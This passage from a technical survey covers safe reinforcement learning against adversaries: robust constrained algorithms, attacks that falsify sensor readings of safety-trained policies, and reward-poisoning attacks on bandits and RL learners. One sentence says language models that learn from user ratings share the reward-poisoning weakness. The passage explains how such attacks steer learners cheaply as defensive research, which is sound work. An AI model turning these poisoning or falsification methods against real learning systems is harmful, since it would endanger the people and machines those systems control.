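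- The model is calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics are plausible in every state and in every episode.
- All episodes have the same length and begin in the same state. A robot that has fallen off its platform must therefore be put back.

Let *T* be the number of episodes, and set the penalty weight to λ = T^κ, for some κ between 0 and ½. The theorem bounds regret and violation by

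R_T = O((L_r + λL_u) β^H C^H H^{1.5} √(TΓ)),

V_T = O(L_u β^H C^H (1 + α) H^{1.5} √(TΓ)).

L_r and L_u measure how abruptly the reward and safety scores can change, *C* combines the other smoothness constants, and Γ measures how hard the model is to learn. For common Gaussian process models, β and Γ grow only like powers of log *T*. Violations are added up across episodes, and safer episodes do not offset them.

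Neither formula grows like √T, though both appear to. The weight λ multiplies the regret and grows with *T*, so the regret grows like T^(½ + κ), ignoring logarithmic factors. The violation formula has a similar problem because it depends on α, which increases as the model's uncertainty falls.

The algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic penalised score. The best safe policy has no shortfall and cannot earn a negative reward, so its penalised score is at least zero. The chosen policy's optimistic score must be at least as high, so its penalty cannot exceed the largest possible reward, and its estimated shortfall cannot exceed that reward divided by λ. This bound allows the same shortfall in every episode, however good the model becomes, and the total allowed over *T* episodes grows roughly like T^(1 − κ). A larger κ reduces violation and increases regret. At κ = ¼, total violation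 and total regret both grow like T^¾.

| Episodes | Total growing like √T | Average | Total growing like T^¾ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 31,600 | 0.032 |

At either rate, the average falls towards zero while the total rises without limit. Under √T growth, an extra episode adds about 1/(2√T), which is 0.005 at the 10,000th episode and 0.0005 at the millionth. A falling average may be good enough if each unit is a scraped bumper, but for high-speed collisions the total matters, and a bound of this type permits any number of them if the system runs for long enough.

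The length of the episode matters even more, because β and *C* are both raised to the power *H*. A small error in the first predicted state leads to a larger one in the next, and in the proof these errors multiply at every step. In the CartPole experiment, the algorithm earned one point per step and collected close to 500, so the episodes lasted about 500 steps. If *C* were only 1.1 and every other factor were 1, the multiplier would be 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. No episode can lose more than 500 points, so even if the bound grew as √T, it would exceed the largest possible total loss until about 10³⁶ episodes. RH-UCRL's bound has the same exponential factor.

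### Results on two simulated tasks

Ganguly and colleagues tested RHC-UCRL on two standard simulated tasks, using an ensemble of neural networks as the model. They compared it only with RH-UCRL, which has no safety constraint.

In CartPole, the learner keeps a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and the adversary perturbs the speeds of the cart and the pole. The cost at each step is the cart's distance from the centre. The threshold on the total cost and the penalty weight were both 30. RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its total cost below the threshold. RH-UCRL received slightly less reward, and after about 1,000 episodes its total cost stayed above the threshold for the rest of training.

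In the Pendulum task, the learner applies torque to hold a pendulum upright, and the adversary perturbs its angle and speed. The learner incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which the pendulum's height is below 0.7. The penalty weight was 50, and the paper's text does not include a cost threshold. RHC-UCRL levelled off after about 1,000 episodes and kept the cost in the safe region. RH-UCRL earned more reward, but its cost was in the unsafe region throughout the evaluation. According to the paper's conclusion, RHC-UCRL earned higher reward, but this was true only on CartPole.

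RH-UCRL's objective does not penalize breaking the limit, so these results show that the penalty works but not that it works better than another safe method. A more informative baseline would have been a learner with one adversary on a weighted sum, the approach criticized in the two-opponent example. Ganguly and colleagues also report no test against a new adversary trained after the policy was frozen.

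The theorem does not strictly cover either task, because neither meets its smoothness assumption. A policy that chooses between two pushes has to jump from one to the other at some point, and the pendulum's cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a height of 0.7. The experiments also used a hand-tuned λ rather than one set from the number of episodes.

### An opponent that takes instructions

During learning, RHC-UCRL chooses the opponent's policy, runs it on the real system and records every action the opponent takes. In the merging example, it would tell the other drivers when to block and when to give way. That is possible on a test track with hired drivers, but a real attacker would not cooperate. In their own example, a car that learns to brake, Curi and colleagues explicitly assume that the experimenter can change the road surface between trials. They call running both the agent's and the opponent's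 policies during training crucial to robust performance.

Much of the guarantee depends on this control over the opponent's actions, because it lets RHC-UCRL test the opponent's hardest push at the start of training and measure its effect. An opponent that chooses its own actions can withhold that push, as in the quadrotor example.

Learning against an opponent that chooses its own policy is much harder. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) measures regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, with no safety constraint. If the opponent's policy is revealed after each episode, the learner can limit regret to the order of the square root of the number of episodes, provided that either the opponent's set of policies or the set used for comparison is small. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that if the policy stays hidden, learning is statistically hard even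 when both sets are small.

The theorem's measure of violation is also weaker than the goal, because it counts only the shortfall against the opponent actually played, whereas regret compares policies against their worst opponents. Suppose the safety limit is 2 and a policy's true safety score is 3 against opponent A and 1 against opponent B. The learner has little data on A, so its pessimistic estimates are 0 for A and 0.5 for B. At a high penalty weight, the algorithm plays A because A has the lower estimate, and it records no violation, although B would have caused a shortfall of 1.

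This gap looks fixable. The algorithm picks an opponent whose pessimistic shortfall is nearly the worst. The true shortfall against any other opponent therefore cannot be much larger than the sum of three terms: the true shortfall against the opponent played, the model's uncertainty about that opponent, and the allowance from the penalty weight. A bound against the worst opponent should then grow at a similar rate, but the theorem does not include one.

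Ganguly and colleagues leave zero violation to future work. Even without an adversary, achieving it requires extra knowledge. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026) mentions a 2025 algorithm that never violates its constraint, assuming it starts with a known safe policy. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) prove that without such a policy, in a system with finitely many states, any algorithm's total violation, summed over steps, must grow at least like √T in the worst case.

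Their algorithm matches that rate, and does better if each unsafe state exceeds the cost threshold by a clear margin. It can then identify the unsafe states after a limited number of visits, so its bound on total violation stops growing. A ledge has such a margin, since a robot is either on the platform or off it. RHC-UCRL's analysis has no such result, and couldn't have one while the penalty weight is fixed in advance, because it allows some violation in each episode.

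### How new is the problem?

Earlier work studied safety-constrained reinforcement learning under explicitly adversarial dynamics, so Ganguly and colleagues' belief that theirs is the first is wrong when stated that broadly. In 2017, Fisac and colleagues had a quadrotor learn inside a safe region computed by treating the wind as an opponent in a game. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained against adversaries that attacked safety or performance.

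The claim is stronger if it refers to guarantees on regret and violation during learning, but similar results exist here too. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that regret and violation both grow like √T in a game between two opposed players with a shared constraint and unknown dynamics. But in that game each player's state moves independently, so the opponent cannot affect the learner's state. Xiong and colleagues also discuss extending their step-by-step method to safe games between two opposed players. RHC-UCRL seems to be new in combining sublinear bounds on regret and on violation without credit with continuous, unknown dynamics that both players influence.

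### Replacing the opponent with a set of models

Most other work on constraints under uncertain dynamics has no opponent. In a robust CMDP, the goal is to find a policy that meets the constraint limit under every model within a given distance of a nominal model, usually a simulator. The set of permitted models serves as the adversary, and its size is the adversary's budget.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that such sets suit passive errors, such as the difference between a simulator and reality, but cannot represent an opponent that adapts to the learner. This overstates the difference, because once an opponent's policy is fixed, the learner faces a single model of how states follow from actions. A set of possible opponents is therefore also a set of models. The worst model in a set can depend on the learner's policy, just as the worst opponent can.

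In practice, the designer has to specify either a set of possible models or a limit on what the opponent can do. Suppose the robot is 5 m from the ledge, and the set contains every model that shifts up to 5% of the probability from one outcome to another. In one of those models, the robot goes over the ledge in a single step with a probability of 5%. An opponent that can push it only 0.1 m per step could not cause that, so specifying a limit on pushes avoids some needless caution. A set of models is better when nobody can list what the opponent might do.

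Because strong duality fails, recent methods for robust CMDPs avoid the weighted sum. One, the epigraph method, treats the reward as a further constraint. It checks whether any policy can reach a given reward while meeting all the original constraints, then raises or lowers that reward in a binary search. Each step of the search requires solving a whole learning problem.

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, remove the search. Their algorithm, RNPG, minimises the larger of two quantities, the worst constraint violation and the main cost divided by a large number. It therefore reduces the violation while the policy breaks a constraint, and mainly reduces the main cost once the policy meets them all. On four small test problems, RNPG ran about two to six times faster than the epigraph method.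 Guaranteeing a policy with no violation requires knowing how far below the limits the best policy stays. Without that figure, the guarantee allows a small violation and the bound on the number of iterations is higher.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, checks each policy against the worst model for every constraint. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, RRPO updates the policy to reduce that violation. If the policy meets every constraint within the tolerance, RRPO improves the reward when it has dropped below the best value so far, and raises the reward target when it hasn't. On a grid with a short, risky path and a longer, safe one, RRPO learned the long path, while a version that treated its training model as accurate learned the short one.

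The first version of the paper claimed that RRPO's error shrinks to zero. Discussion during peer review exposed a mistake in the proof, and the corrected theorem leaves an error proportional to the width of the set of models. Preparing for a stronger adversary therefore loosens the guarantee on the answer, however long the algorithm runs.

Other methods change how the algorithm finds or organises the worst-case models. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) trains the adversarial dynamics step by step alongside the policy and keeps them inside the permitted set. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides the set into levels at increasing distances from the nominal model to make the computation manageable.

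RNPG and RRPO both aim for a final policy that satisfies the constraints, but unlike RHC-UCRL, they do not limit violations during learning. They also assume a reliable way to calculate a policy's worst case. A learner that has to estimate the worst case from live trials can have far too little information. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) studies this problem without a safety constraint. Its learner gathers data only under nominal conditions, which may rarely lead to the situations that matter most in the worst case. The paper proves that, for some sets of models, any learner's regret must include an exponentially large factor. An algorithm that controls the opponent can create such situations on purpose, but on a real machine each one risks breaking the safety limit.

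## Falsified sensor readings and policies trained to be safe

RHC-UCRL has to observe the true state at every step, which it cannot do if an adversary falsifies the sensors. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested policies that were trained under a safety constraint and had few or no violations in clean tests. When an adversary changed each reading slightly, violations rose sharply in all six tasks.

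### Policies that earn more by being unsafe

Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy is unsafe, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one. If a task has no tempting policies, an algorithm that only maximises reward ends up with a safe policy, although it may still break the safety limit while it learns.

Tempting policies also explain why the best safe policy tends to use its whole cost allowance. Suppose the parcel robot may spend an average of one step per trip beyond its warning line. A careful route earns 20 points and averages 0.2 such steps, while the route along the ledge earns 30 points and averages 4.2. If the robot takes the ledge route on a random fifth of its trips, its average cost is

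0.2 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.0,

and it earns 22 points instead of 20. The same kind of mixing improves any safe policy that costs less than the threshold, so the best one must sit exactly at the threshold. The proof assumes that the robot can pick a policy at random before each trip, but Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold in most tasks without this.

The result is about average cost. If the threshold is zero, it implies only that the best safe policy never breaks the limit. That policy may still run very close to the limit, because reward is often highest there. For example, a car rewarded for speed but limited to 10 km/h does best just below 10 km/h, where a small error in the speed reading can push it over the limit.

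### Raising the cost and raising the reward

The adversary may change each reading by at most ε. In one of Liu and colleagues' attacks, the adversary chooses the false reading that leads the policy to the action with the highest predicted safety cost. In the other, it chooses the reading that leads to the action with the highest predicted reward.

If a robot is following the best safe policy, an attack that raises its reward must make it unsafe, because the policy under attack becomes a "tempting" one, meaning that it earns more than any safe policy. The argument requires an attack budget large enough to raise the reward, and it applies strictly only to the best safe policy. An overcautious policy can earn more under attack and still be safe.

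Operators may not notice such an attack. Liu and colleagues point out that speed and progress towards a goal are easy to monitor, while a safety signal may show nothing until a collision. Alarms also tend to be triggered by unusually poor performance but not by unusually good performance, since it is hard to define when a vehicle has arrived suspiciously early. An attack that reduces reward is more likely to trigger an alarm, and it may keep the robot away from danger. An older attack, which looks for the largest change in the policy's action, reduced reward effectively but often failed to raise the cost. On one task it did less harm than random errors.

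### How much harm one false reading can do

Let V(s) be the expected total of future costs from state *s*, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Liu and colleagues prove that falsifying the reading in *s*, and no later reading, raises this total by at most

2Lε(p·C + γC/(1 − γ)).

- *L* measures how abruptly the policy reacts. A change of ε in the reading alters the probability of any group of actions by at most Lε.
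- *p* is the highest probability, under any action, that the next state is unsafe.
- *C* is the largest possible cost of one step.

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 × (0.1 + 9) = 0.91. For comparison, a robot that is unsafe at every step has a total cost of 10.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the term with *p* that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states, but in this example that term contributes only 0.01 of the 0.91. Moving far enough away to make *p* zero lowers the bound to 0.90, while making the policy react half as abruptly halves the bound. The 9 comes from assuming that every later step could be unsafe after one wrong action. A robot in the middle of its platform would have time to correct the mistake, which the bound doesn't account for, so distance probably matters much more than the formula suggests. A policy can also be too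 smooth, since one with L = 0 ignores its sensors entirely.

If the adversary falsifies every reading, the corresponding bound for a whole episode is far looser. With the same numbers, and *p* at 0.1 in every state, it allows the total cost to exceed the threshold by about 25.5, which guarantees nothing because the total cannot exceed 10. Even with a threshold of zero, the bound falls below 10 only when ε is below about 0.028.

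### Training on false readings

Adversarial training exposes the policy to the attack while it learns. In each round, the simulator runs the policy on falsified readings, and a safe learning algorithm updates the policy using the resulting rewards and costs. The attacker then adapts to the new policy. Liu and colleagues used a penalty method as the learning algorithm.

If the finished policy meets the constraint under the attack that raises cost the most, it also meets the constraint under every other attack within the budget. As in training against simulated disturbances, this guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst attack.

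The tests used simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for crossing a side boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for running around a circle but must stay in a region narrower than the circle. The budget was 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for the other robots. The table gives averages over 50 episodes and five training runs. Its last two columns are for policies trained against the reward-raising attack. Entries for cost under attack list the result of the cost-raising attack first, then the result of the reward-raising attack.

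| Task | Clean reward, standard | Clean cost, standard | Attacked cost, standard | Clean reward, adversarial training | Attacked cost, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 184 / 184 | 498 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 79 / 79 | 226 | 3.6 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 66 / 121 | 596 | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 39 / 89 | 275 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
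| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 24 / 20 | 358 | 6.8 / 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 67 / 81 | 123 | 5.7 / 3.0 |

Adversarial training kept the cost under attack below 7 in every case, but it reduced reward in the absence of an attack by between 11% (Car-Run) and 49% (Drone-Circle). Training on random errors did not give the same protection, and on Car-Run a policy trained that way still had a cost of 184 under either attack.

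The reward-raising attack did clearly more harm than the cost-raising one on three tasks, but it was not always hard to notice. With standard training, it raised the reward on four tasks, for example from 561 to 625 on Car-Run. But the reward fell by a third on Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 on Drone-Circle, and an operator watching only the reward would have seen both drops. The adversarially trained car's reward also rose under this attack, from 498 to 552, with a cost of almost zero. The car had been driving more cautiously than necessary, so it could speed up without breaking the limit.

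Liu and colleagues also tried regularisation, which penalises the policy for responding differently to the true and false readings. On Car-Run this kept the cost under attack between 12 and 14, but on Ant-Run the reward-raising attack still produced a cost of 123, no better than standard training.

### Errors that are linked over time

Liu and colleagues' attacks set each false reading without regard to the last one. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) study attacks in which each error can differ from the previous one by only a limited amount, and this limit grows as the errors accumulate. A position reading might be wrong by 1 cm, then 3 cm, then 6 cm. An adversary that can choose any error within the budget at every step could also produce this sequence, so linking the errors does not make the adversary more powerful. But a smooth drift may be harder to distinguish from sensor wear,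 and a policy trained against one type of attack may be weak against another.

TCRL estimates the worst case directly, without training an attacker. A neural network predicts the highest future cost of any action the policy could take in response to any reading within the budget, and training keeps this estimate under the threshold. Two further constraints make rewards less correlated over time and limit how fast their distribution changes. Xu and colleagues intend these constraints to stop an attacker from learning the reward function from past rewards.

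TCRL's reported reduction in safety cost of "up to 190.77 times" comes from Car-Run, where TCRL's cost was 0.18 and that of a policy trained on random noise was 34.52. A policy trained against the cost-raising attack is a much more relevant comparison, and its cost was 0.36.

| Task | Time-linked attack, adversarial training | Time-linked attack, TCRL | Cost-raising attack, adversarial training | Cost-raising attack, TCRL |
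|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Under the time-linked attack, TCRL had a large advantage on the two tasks with a ball-shaped robot and a small advantage on the car tasks. Under the plain cost-raising attack, adversarial training was safer on all four tasks. The time-linked attack also tries to reduce reward, so these results do not isolate the effect of linking the errors over time.

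That attack may not have been very strong against TCRL. On Car-Run it raised TCRL's reward from 760 to 900, although one of the attack's two aims was to lower the reward. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to TCRL's cautious policy, but it could also mean that a better attacker would do more damage. When they removed the two reward constraints, the cost under attack fell to zero on two tasks and rose slightly on the other two, while the reward fell on all four. TCRL's safety therefore seems to come from its worst-case cost estimate, while the reward constraints mainly recover performance.

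### Testing against many attackers

Regularisation requires a weight, which designers usually choose by trial and then leave fixed. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) treats robustness as a constraint instead. In two of its three methods, the designer states how much reward the policy may lose under the worst attack, such as 20%. The method then adjusts the weight according to an estimated bound on that loss, much as penalty methods adjust theirs according to the safety cost.

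Each method was tested on three simulated robots, against 2,328 attackers per robot. The earlier evaluations cited for comparison used 30, 50 or 216. On Walker2d, a policy trained with fixed-weight regularisation earned 6,129 points in clean tests but only 401 under the most damaging attack. Adjusting the weight raised the worst result to 3,866. It also raised the worst result on HalfCheetah from 3,796 to 4,802, but slightly lowered the one on Hopper, from 1,129 to 1,074. A stricter tolerance did not always help. One version did far worse on HalfCheetah when it allowed a 10% loss than when it allowed 20%.

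Andam and colleagues measured reward, not safety cost, so these gains may not carry over to safety constraints. The drop from 6,129 to 401 is still a reason to be careful with the low costs in the two tables above, because each was measured under only a handful of attacks.

### Attackers that know less, and teams of robots

The attacks so far require access to the policy or to its estimates of future cost and reward. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can succeed without inspecting or querying the policy, using 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching task environment to practise in. The attacker uses these to estimate which states safe behaviour avoids, then chooses false readings that it predicts will lead the system to those states.

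At the largest budgets tested, the average cost rose from 1.1 to 125 for a car on the Circle task and from 0 to 256 for a drone on the Run task, in episodes of up to 300 steps. The attack did more harm than random errors in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, and more than both of Liu and colleagues' attacks in 7. Recordings of another safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the policy under attack, so keeping a robot's own logs secret offers limited protection.

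Fan and colleagues also attacked a small physical robot that steered by camera around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments under attack, compared with none of 20 without interference and none of 5 with random errors of the same size. The attack altered the data after the software processed the camera image, so the test represents a compromised computer, not a misleading object on the track.

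They then tried policies that Liu and colleagues had released, and this time regularisation did better than adversarial training. On the car's Circle task at a budget of 0.10, standard training gave a cost of 97, the two kinds of adversarial training gave 65 and 67, and regularisation that used the cost-raising attack gave 0.8. On the drone's Run task, adversarial training did worse than standard training. The size of the errors may explain part of the reversal. Liu and colleagues' main tests used 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones, so if the released policies were trained at those levels, the new test used errors two to four times as large. Regularisation also lowered performance in clean runs, where the safest drone policy earned 553 points instead of 1,137.

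Driving more slowly also protected the car, which supports the case for keeping a distance from the boundary. On the Run task, policies from a different learning algorithm earned 7 to 15% less reward than the standard policy. They had no violations at budgets up to 0.10, and at 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy.

In a team, false readings for a few robots can endanger all of them. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, falsify the observations of some members and assume that the others will try to compensate. In a simulated task where six agents controlled robotic hands, false readings for three agents raised one algorithm's team cost from 0 to 21.4, while the reward rose slightly, from 619 to 627.

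Zhu and colleagues' bound on the harm from one step grows in proportion to the size of the errors, but with the square of the number of compromised agents. Going from one compromised agent to three therefore multiplies the bound by nine. The measured cost grew more slowly, from 8.3 with one compromised agent to 21.4 with three. The attack assumes full access to the policies. Zhu and colleagues suggest detecting the attack by comparing predicted with observed safety cost, but they do not test a defence.

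### When the learner itself reads false data

These studies either attack policies that have finished learning or train policies in simulators. After a false reading, a finished policy can recover if its next reading is true and a safe action is still available. A policy that is still learning may keep relying on the false reading, because it used that reading to decide what else is safe to try.

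Suppose the parcel robot is tuning its braking delay with SafeOpt. It stops 0.5 m from the ledge, but its sensor reads 0.6 m. At a top speed of 2 m/s, the algorithm certifies delays up to 0.3 seconds longer, which could carry the robot 0.6 m further and over the ledge. If the designer knows that the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the algorithm can subtract 0.1 m from every reading and certify at most 0.25 extra seconds. Without this correction, later true readings may not help, because SafeOpt never loosens its bounds or withdraws a delay it certified by mistake.

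The correction also lets the adversary stop exploration. If the sensor reports 0.1 m too little, the robot subtracts another 0.1 m and stops trying longer delays when the true gap is 0.2 m.

A safety controller needs a similar margin, since it also acts on a reading. The quadrotor falling at 2 m/s needed 0.57 m to stop in the worst wind. If its altimeter reads 0.1 m too high, the controller takes over at a true height of 0.47 m, and the vehicle hits the floor at about 0.8 m/s. To allow for errors of 0.1 m in altitude and 0.2 m/s in speed, the controller has to take over when the altimeter reads 0.79 m. Fisac and colleagues' motion-capture system avoided this problem. False readings could also have distorted their estimate of the wind, and therefore the disturbance bound.

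A wider margin is not always enough when an adversary controls both the wind and the sensor. Suppose the robot on the three-cell bridge from earlier can move one cell per step before a gust pushes it up to one cell either way. With true readings, it can stay safe forever by stepping inwards from either edge and standing still in the middle. With false readings but no wind, it can stay safe by standing still. But if there is wind and the sensor always reports the middle cell, the robot could be in any of the three cells after the first gust. At the left edge it must step right, but at the right edge that step would take it off the bridge. No action is safe in all three cells, so the robust invariant set is empty.

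None of these five studies tests a certified safety controller on false state estimates. Fan and colleagues come closest, attacking a simulated car whose controller had a speed filter after the learned policy. The attack raised the average number of steps above the speed limit from 0.01 to 11.9 per episode, while the reward fell by only about 4%. The paper does not specify whether the filter used the falsified readings or the true speed, so the result does not show how a filter with correct data would perform.

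Training against false readings can itself reduce exploration. Liu and colleagues increased the size of the errors gradually, because a strong adversary at the start may stop the learner from exploring. When they combined regularisation with their own two attacks, some policies learned almost nothing, and on Ant-Circle the reward stayed below 1. They attribute this partly to the regularisation penalty, which discouraged the policy from exploring high-reward states. On a deployed robot, adversarial training would mean deliberately falsifying its sensor readings while it moves near real hazards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that having to attack the robot during data collection could make their method expensive in the real world.

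## Corrupted rewards and cost signals during learning

A deployed robot can read its position correctly and still learn the wrong behavior if someone alters the reward it receives for its actions. In large online services, one module picks the action and others collect the reward and update the policy. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker can change the reward in transit between these modules. If users supply the reward, an attacker can corrupt it without breaking into the system. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) gives fake product reviews and fraudulent clicks as examples. Language models that learn from users' ratings have the same weakness.

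### Why rare exploration makes the attack cheap

The simplest setting is the bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Suppose the parcel robot chooses between two routes on every trip. The inner route scores 0.9, and the ledge route scores 0.6 after a deduction for near misses. An attacker who wants the robot to take the ledge route sees which route it took and can then alter the recorded score. The size of the attack is the total amount by which it alters scores.

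UCB1, a standard bandit rule, picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times the learner has picked that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the learner picks the option and grows very slowly while the learner ignores it.

Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.8 from the score whenever the robot takes the inner route. That route now appears to score 0.1, which is 0.5 less than the ledge route. If an option appears worse than the best one by Δ, UCB1 picks it at most (8 ln T)/Δ² times on average over *T* rounds, plus a constant of about 4. For a million rounds and a Δ of 0.5, the leading term is 442, so on average the attacker subtracts at most about 442 × 0.8 = 354 in total. The robot takes the ledge route on almost all of the million trips and loses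 0.3 each time, or about 300,000 in total.

The bound allows for random rewards, but the scores in this example are constant, so UCB1 takes the inner route only about 109 times. The attacker changes the scores by a total of about 87. If the attacker then stopped, the robot would not test the inner route again for roughly 90,000 trips, because the route's bonus would first have to grow large enough for UCB1 to pick it.

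The attacker needs to change the scores only slightly in total because it alters them only when the robot tries the inner route, and an efficient learner rarely tries an option that looks bad. Going from one million trips to ten million adds only 74 to the bound of 442 on the total change. If the attacker instead raised the score of the ledge route, it would have to do so on nearly every trip, for a total change of about 300,000. More exploration increases the change required but doesn't prevent the attack. A robot that picked its route at random on 10% of trips would take the inner route about 50,000 times, which raises the total change required to 40,000. It would still take the ledge route on all other trips, and without an attack it would lose about 15,000 in reward through its random choices.

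Jun and colleagues prove that subtracting a fixed amount works only if the amount exceeds the largest true gap between the target and another option. Subtracting 0.2 would leave the inner route 0.1 ahead. Because an attacker may not know the gap, Jun and colleagues also design attacks that estimate it from the observed rewards. The total these attacks subtract grows only with log T against two common learners. One uses a version of UCB with different constants from those above, and the other picks at random with a probability that falls like 1/t. Both learners pick the attacker's target in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero as T grows.

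### Learners built for adversarial rewards

Some bandit algorithms, such as Exp3, assume that an adversary may choose the rewards. They randomise their choices and guarantee low regret for any sequence of rewards. Ma and Zhou show that this guarantee lets an attacker steer the learner by altering its rewards. Regret is calculated from the rewards the learner receives, so the guarantee still holds when they are altered. The altered rewards make the attacker's target the best option, so a learner with low regret has to pick it nearly every time.

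The attacker needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows, not which algorithm it uses. If regret grows like √T and the target's reward always stays a fixed distance above the minimum, the attacker's total change to the rewards also grows like √T. A learner with lower regret can be steered with smaller total changes. If the target sometimes earns the minimum reward, the attacker also has to raise that reward, and the total change grows like T^¾. Ma and Zhou prove a matching lower bound for attacks that work without knowledge of the algorithm.

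An attacker can also steer a system while its regret stays low. Ma and Zhou describe a recommender with two products that attract equally many clicks. If one seller makes the system always show its product, the system loses no clicks and has no regret, but the other seller loses all its sales.

### When a full reinforcement learner resists

In reinforcement learning, the attacker targets a whole policy. Earlier work mostly gave conditions under which an attack succeeds. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that also identifies when no attack can succeed with only a little corruption of the rewards. The test applies to linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action.

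The test looks for false rewards that leave rewards on the target policy's path unchanged, make every departure from that path look worse by at least a margin ε, and keep the weights within the model's normal bounds. If the largest possible ε is above zero, an attacker can steer any learner whose average regret tends to zero, with average corruption per episode that also tends to zero. As in the bandit, the attacker corrupts rewards only when the learner departs from the target. If no positive ε exists, a successful attack requires total corruption proportional to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no defence.

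Suppose the parcel robot assumes that its score is proportional to its load. A full load scores 0.8 and a half load scores 0.4. To get the robot to carry half loads, an attacker would have to make it learn that extra load lowers its score. But every unaltered half-load trip scores 0.4, which moves the robot's estimate back towards the truth. The attacker would therefore have to alter the half-load trips too, and these would be nearly all of the trips if the attack worked.

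If every action in every state has its own reward, uncorrupted rewards for one action give no information about another, and this protection disappears. Whether an attack can succeed then depends on how far the attacker may change a single reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover a threshold from earlier work for this case, below which no attack can make the learner adopt the target policy.

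They also approximated more complex environments with linear models, and the test correctly predicted which of these were easy to attack. They warn that the prediction may not hold for the original environment. The result also applies to only one target policy, so an attacker who fails to install it may succeed with another.

### Combining optimism with elimination

Corruption-robust exploration protects a learner when an adversary corrupts some of its training episodes. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) let the adversary choose the rewards and transitions in *C* episodes. The learner knows neither *C* nor which episodes are corrupt. Regret is the reward lost under the true rewards, so collecting forged rewards does not reduce it.

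Lykouris and colleagues note that corruption in the initial episodes can do lasting damage to optimistic learners such as UCB1, which rely on those episodes to explore. Elimination is a more robust method for bandits. It samples all remaining options equally and drops an option only when the evidence against it is strong. But elimination is far too slow when a task takes many steps. Suppose a robot must pass ten pairs of doors and only one door in each pair leads on. If it chooses at random, it reaches the end once in 1,024 episodes on average, and with twenty pairs, about once in a million.

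Lykouris and colleagues combine the two methods by running several learners in parallel. The fastest learner receives most of the episodes and tolerates little corruption. Slower learners each receive a smaller, randomly chosen share. If 64 episodes are corrupted, a learner that receives one episode in 64 will get one of them on average, so its estimates stay nearly clean. When a slow learner eliminates an action, the faster ones must drop it too. Each learner can explore optimistically among the actions that remain.

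The regret grows at most like (C + 1)(√T + C), leaving out factors for the number of states, actions and steps. It can be much lower if the best actions are clearly better than the others. Because the bound is multiplied by C + 1, even a few corrupted episodes loosen the guarantee considerably.

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) gives a regret bound in which corruption is an added term rather than a multiplier. The bound depends on the total size of the changes rather than the number of corrupted episodes, so a small change counts for less than a large one. The main algorithm treats each policy as a single bandit option and never eliminates one permanently. It works in periods of increasing length and tries a policy less often the worse it looked in the previous period. If an adversary makes a good policy look bad at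 the start, later periods contain enough uncorrupted data to correct the estimate, as long as total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Chen and colleagues prove separate bounds for an adversary that must commit to its changes before it sees the learner's choice and for one that can make them afterward. The table compares the growth rates for a million episodes with a maximum reward of 1 each, when the adversary changes only rewards, by 1 in every corrupted episode. It leaves out constants and the factors for the numbers of states, actions and steps.

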